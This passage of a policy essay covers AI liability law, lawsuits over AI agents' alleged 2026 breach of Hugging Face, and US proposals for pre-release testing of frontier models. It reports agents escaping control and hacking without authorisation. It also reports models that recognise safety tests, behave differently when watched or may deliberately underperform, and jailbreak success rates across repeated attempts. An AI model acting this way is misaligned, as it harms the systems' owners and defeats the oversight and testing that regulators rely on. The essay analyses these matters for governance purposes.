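Strict liability might also hurt defenders. A strictly liable company pays for the attacks its model enables but earns nothing from the attacks its model prevents, so it might refuse to give a model like Mythos Preview to the maintainers of open-source software, who need it but can't pay much. This objection isn't decisive, because builders are strictly liable for blasting accidents and still use dynamite, adding the cost of accidents to their prices. A legislature could also exempt supervised defensive work from strict liability.

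The hardest problem is that a catastrophe could cost more than any developer can pay. Suppose a company that can pay at most $2 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion loss. The expected loss to society is $500 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $20 million, so it has far too little reason to prevent the harm. Negligence law has the same weakness. The usual answer is compulsory insurance, but Anthropic told prospective investors in November that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. Reactor owners must now carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and the law caps what they owe beyond that.

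Strict liability therefore looks most useful for harm that a large company can afford to compensate, such as a break-in by its own AI agents. The threat of paying damages is a poor substitute for preventing the much larger disasters that worry governments.

### The lawsuits over AI hacking

Three suits filed in California in autumn 2026 concern hacking by AI agents, and no court appears to have decided any of them. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. LASST is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices, and wants an injunction against further unauthorised access (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents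 hacking again*).

LASST argues that OpenAI also broke California's computer crime law, which applies only to someone who gains access "knowingly". LASST must therefore show what people at OpenAI knew, and it alleges that they either had actual knowledge or were wilfully blind. Although Hugging Face was the victim, LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

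OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that its agents acted on their own. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Developers can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. Anthropic warned in September that liability for autonomous AI was still an open legal question (Kovacs, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, 2026).

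On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Four days later, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public. He wants penalties and a court order to remove the danger. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by withholding details of other incidents. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

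None of the three suits is a negligence claim for damages by the victim of a hack. Private plaintiffs can't get damages under the Unfair Competition Law, but the state can seek up to $2,500 per violation. The courts could therefore decide all three suits without settling what reasonable care with a frontier model requires.

One case does combine a cyberattack with a negligence claim. Criminals broke into the data company Mixpanel in November 2025, and people and businesses with OpenAI accounts sued Mixpanel and OpenAI. Alston Privacy's summary of the case does not suggest that the criminals used AI. OpenAI asked the court to send the claims to private arbitration, which customers accept in its terms of use. A hospital that has never been a customer has not accepted those terms and could insist on going to court.

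### Safety documents as evidence

Either side can use industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In 1932 Learned Hand ruled against the owners of two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

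The same reasoning applies to AI companies that compete to release models quickly. Lawfare's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) noted that several developers had begun testing for dangerous abilities and installing safeguards, but warned that one company's irresponsible practices could weaken the others' incentives to be careful. A developer that tests less than its competitors is vulnerable to a negligence claim, because they have shown that more testing is practical. Matching their testing gives it a decent defence, though a court could still find all of them negligent.

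Breaking its own published framework doesn't automatically prove a company negligent, since it may have promised more than reasonable care demands. But the framework is persuasive evidence that the promised precaution was feasible and that the company thought it worthwhile. Bonta makes this argument against OpenAI, alleging that it failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about how securely it tested its models. Bonta also points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and calls the Hugging Face breach "entirely foreseeable".

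The nonprofits rely on much broader statements, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Such remarks make it hard to deny knowing that AI is dangerous in general, but they are weak evidence about whether a particular filter was worth $20 million. An alert from the test that went wrong is much better evidence, so LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

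A developer usually can't protect itself by staying ignorant of its model's risks, because courts ask what a careful developer would have found out, and a company that never tested its model would have to explain why. Knowledge does raise a company's exposure if it fails to act. California juries can award punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a company that consciously disregarded other people's safety, which is why allegations of ignored warnings are so dangerous to OpenAI. A Florida consumer protection suit, unrelated to hacking, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

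In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford over its Pinto car, whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million. Ford's mistake was to sell the car unchanged after its own crash tests had revealed the weakness, when it could have made each car safer for a few dollars. A developer whose tests reveal a danger should fix it or record at the time why the fix would cost more than it was worth, although a jury may find even an honest calculation callous once somebody has died.

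## US proposals to require proof before release

Several 2026 US plans would go further than negligence law by requiring developers to show that a model is safe enough before any harm occurs. CAISI, the federal testing centre, currently tests models before release only with their developers' agreement. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic's chief executive wrote three of the four plans compared below, and all three have a commercial interest in the rules they recommend.

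### Who would judge, and with what power

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, asks Congress to make CAISI's evaluation compulsory for the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would make the release decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also hire an auditor every year, as Illinois will require from 2028.

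Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, critiques the blueprint provision by provision. Khan argues that, because of the deadline, the evaluation would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with them. OpenAI also uses the term "severe risk" in several provisions without defining it. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, so CAISI would have to develop the methods with the companies whose systems it was evaluating.

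OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI was ready, California would lose its working law with nothing to replace it. Khan also suggests that government staff might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, goes further, arguing that developers should have to document a safety argument before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

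*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), which names no author, proposes that the government regulate models much as it regulates nuclear material. Within six months, federal agencies and the national laboratories would define hazard levels for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and set the safeguards required at each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check the safeguards during development. The precedents are bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and the Pentagon staff stationed in weapons factories.

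The same document proposes civil penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore warning signs, though it discusses these penalties mainly in connection with military AI. Surprisingly, it gives the examiners no explicit power to stop training or a release, even though it calls them "the referee".

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also published in November, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has begun working with resident evaluators, who are supposed to have much the same access as employees. In June, according to Khan, the company proposed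 testing modelled on aviation, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing before release "at the true frontier", on top of the developer's own tests and independent assessments. A law passed in advance would let officials respond in steps, first demanding more information or testing, then imposing safeguards and conditions on release, and finally restricting access to computing power. Microsoft also wants graduated limits on research that AI systems carry out by themselves.

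| Plan | Who judges | Main evidence | Could a bad result stop training? | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI tests; the developer decides | CAISI's findings, the developer's published response, yearly audits | No | No |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, November | Federal agencies set hazard levels; resident examiners check | Tests showing that safeguards match the hazard level | No stated power | No stated power |
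| Amodei, November | Outside testers, resident evaluators and the government | Risk assessments, tests, audits | Yes | Yes, under Anthropic's June proposal |
| Microsoft, December | Government testers, with independent assessors | Company, independent and government tests | Yes, through limits on autonomous research and computing power | Yes, through conditions and restrictions |

### One hacking model under two plans

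Suppose Congress has enacted one of these plans and a developer wants to release a new model in four weeks. Government testers find that the model, with its safeguards switched off, takes over a well-defended simulated network in nine of ten attempts. They then test it with the safeguards on and find a way past them in two days. They recommend strengthening the filter and limiting access to defenders for three months.

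Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could release the model on schedule, but it would have to publish the test results and explain why it had rejected the advice, which might embarrass it and alarm its customers. If criminals then used the model to shut down a hospital, the test would not have prevented the attack. The patients' lawyers could, however, use the results in court to show that the developer had foreseen the danger and knew of a precaution that the government's testers thought worthwhile.

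Under Microsoft's plan, officials could make the stronger filter and the three months of restricted access conditions of release, so that hospitals and software makers have time to repair flaws. Microsoft also wants companies to verify the identity of customers who get special access to high-risk abilities, to make it harder for criminals to pose as defenders. Congress would still have to decide which test results justify which restriction. Otherwise the developer could fairly complain, as Anthropic did in June, that officials had acted without a published standard.

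The two plans' outcomes would differ less if the developer kept the model for its own staff. Both plans require government testing before release, so neither would necessarily require it for a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's plan would have private assessors examine powerful internal models periodically, perhaps months after a dangerous test. A resident examiner would have a better chance of intervening. On 27 June, for example, an examiner at OpenAI could have read the alert about the agents' scanning and asked why the test was continuing.

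### Measuring a nuclear hazard and testing a model

The US Department of Energy classifies nuclear facilities mainly by the type and amount of radioactive material they hold. Two competent inspectors should reach nearly the same classification, and better software doesn't make the material more dangerous.

AI testers have no comparable quantity to measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, instead reports percentages. In November it put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has the same chance of success p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

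1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 attempts, this gives about 95% for Gemini 4 Neon and 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure and developers ban accounts. But the calculation shows that a hazard level would depend heavily on how persistent the testers assumed an attacker would be, so a regulator could call the same safeguard strong after one attempt and weak after 50.

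The software around a model affects its behaviour, as OpenAI found with the software around ChatGPT in ExploitGym. A new tool can also make a released model more capable without changing the model, so a hazard level assigned in March might be wrong by June.

The framework's other precedent, the biosafety levels used in American laboratories, is a closer analogy for AI. The right level depends on the organism and on what researchers plan to do with it. Work that could spray an infectious agent into the air may need stricter precautions than routine diagnosis. Similarly, regulators could classify a model together with its tools, users and safeguards. They would still need to test it without safeguards, in case someone stole the weights.

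Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said so during safety tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of that recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently in a customer's network. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might also deliberately do badly on it.

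Tests are better at proving danger than safety. If a model takes over a simulated network, it has the ability to do so, at least on a network like that one. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. A developer that relies on such a failure as evidence of safety should show how hard the testers tried and what would happen if they were wrong. Its plan might include a gradual release, monitoring and a tested way to withdraw the model. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of ability.

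Bank supervision only partly supports the case for resident examiners. Examiners can follow decisions as they happen and read records that a company would never publish. But the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, found that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed. Resident examiners at AI companies would also need the power to set deadlines and stop dangerous work.

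An AI evaluator whose income depends on the developer could face pressure similar to that on the Boeing employees who helped certify the 737 MAX. US regulators had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to those employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

Government testers can come under political pressure too. In PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the Associated Press reports that officials at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. After the dispute over Claude Fable 5, a developer on bad terms with the administration might doubt that it would get a fair test. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised its voluntary testing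 framework in August but had not published it by September, so outsiders could not check a decision against the rules.

### The charge of regulatory capture

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules or influence the regulator for their own benefit. Anthropic can afford auditors and months of testing more easily than a start-up. Khan raises a similar concern about OpenAI's blueprint, comparing its audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it became a serious competitor. Khan thinks the effect depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

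OpenAI's answer is to apply the requirements only to the most capable systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the November plan, Amodei (2026) replies that Anthropic has advocated regulation even when this led to accusations of hype or capture, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In passages of the November essay quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei proposes letting states pass stricter laws in most areas and keeping developers liable for careless harm even if they had obeyed the new rules. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either.

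Anthropic has not been consistent about this, however. In October it confirmed that it had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's casualty and $1 billion thresholds, so the likelihood of an $800 million attack would not be enough. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already is.

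The October draft suggests that rules written by developers may be too weak as well as too burdensome for competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups share Sacks's distrust of the companies but draw the opposite conclusion. In a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they call for the government to set binding standards because companies "cannot be trusted" to write them.

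Lawmakers can judge these plans partly by how much each provision would burden the company behind it. OpenAI's deadline and its ban on blocking releases would burden OpenAI very little, so they deserve the most suspicion. Amodei's waiting period would first affect whichever company had the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic. Microsoft's customer checks would burden its own cloud business, although Microsoft also sells identity-verification software. The risk of regulatory capture therefore justifies examining each provision closely, but it is a weak reason to reject compulsory testing, which people outside the industry also want.

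### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals. Each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
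| What a developer needs for release | To meet government safety standards | Government approval | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block the model |
| Who is behind it | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Stage in early December | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate | Revised version of a July bill |

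The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining the resident examiners of the November framework with the powers that Amodei and Microsoft propose. Its sponsors announced it on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and published a draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would test a model both before a company used it internally and before release, so the tests would cover research models like OpenAI's. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models improved and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

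Lawmakers have become less willing to override state AI laws. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on developers, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Newsweek reports that the older Great American AI Act, which would override them, was still a draft in December and had not been introduced.

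Bills that haven't passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In the meantime, the White House is relying on pressure. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

If the SAFE AI Act passes, most of it would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimates, it could grow about 14-fold in those 18 months.
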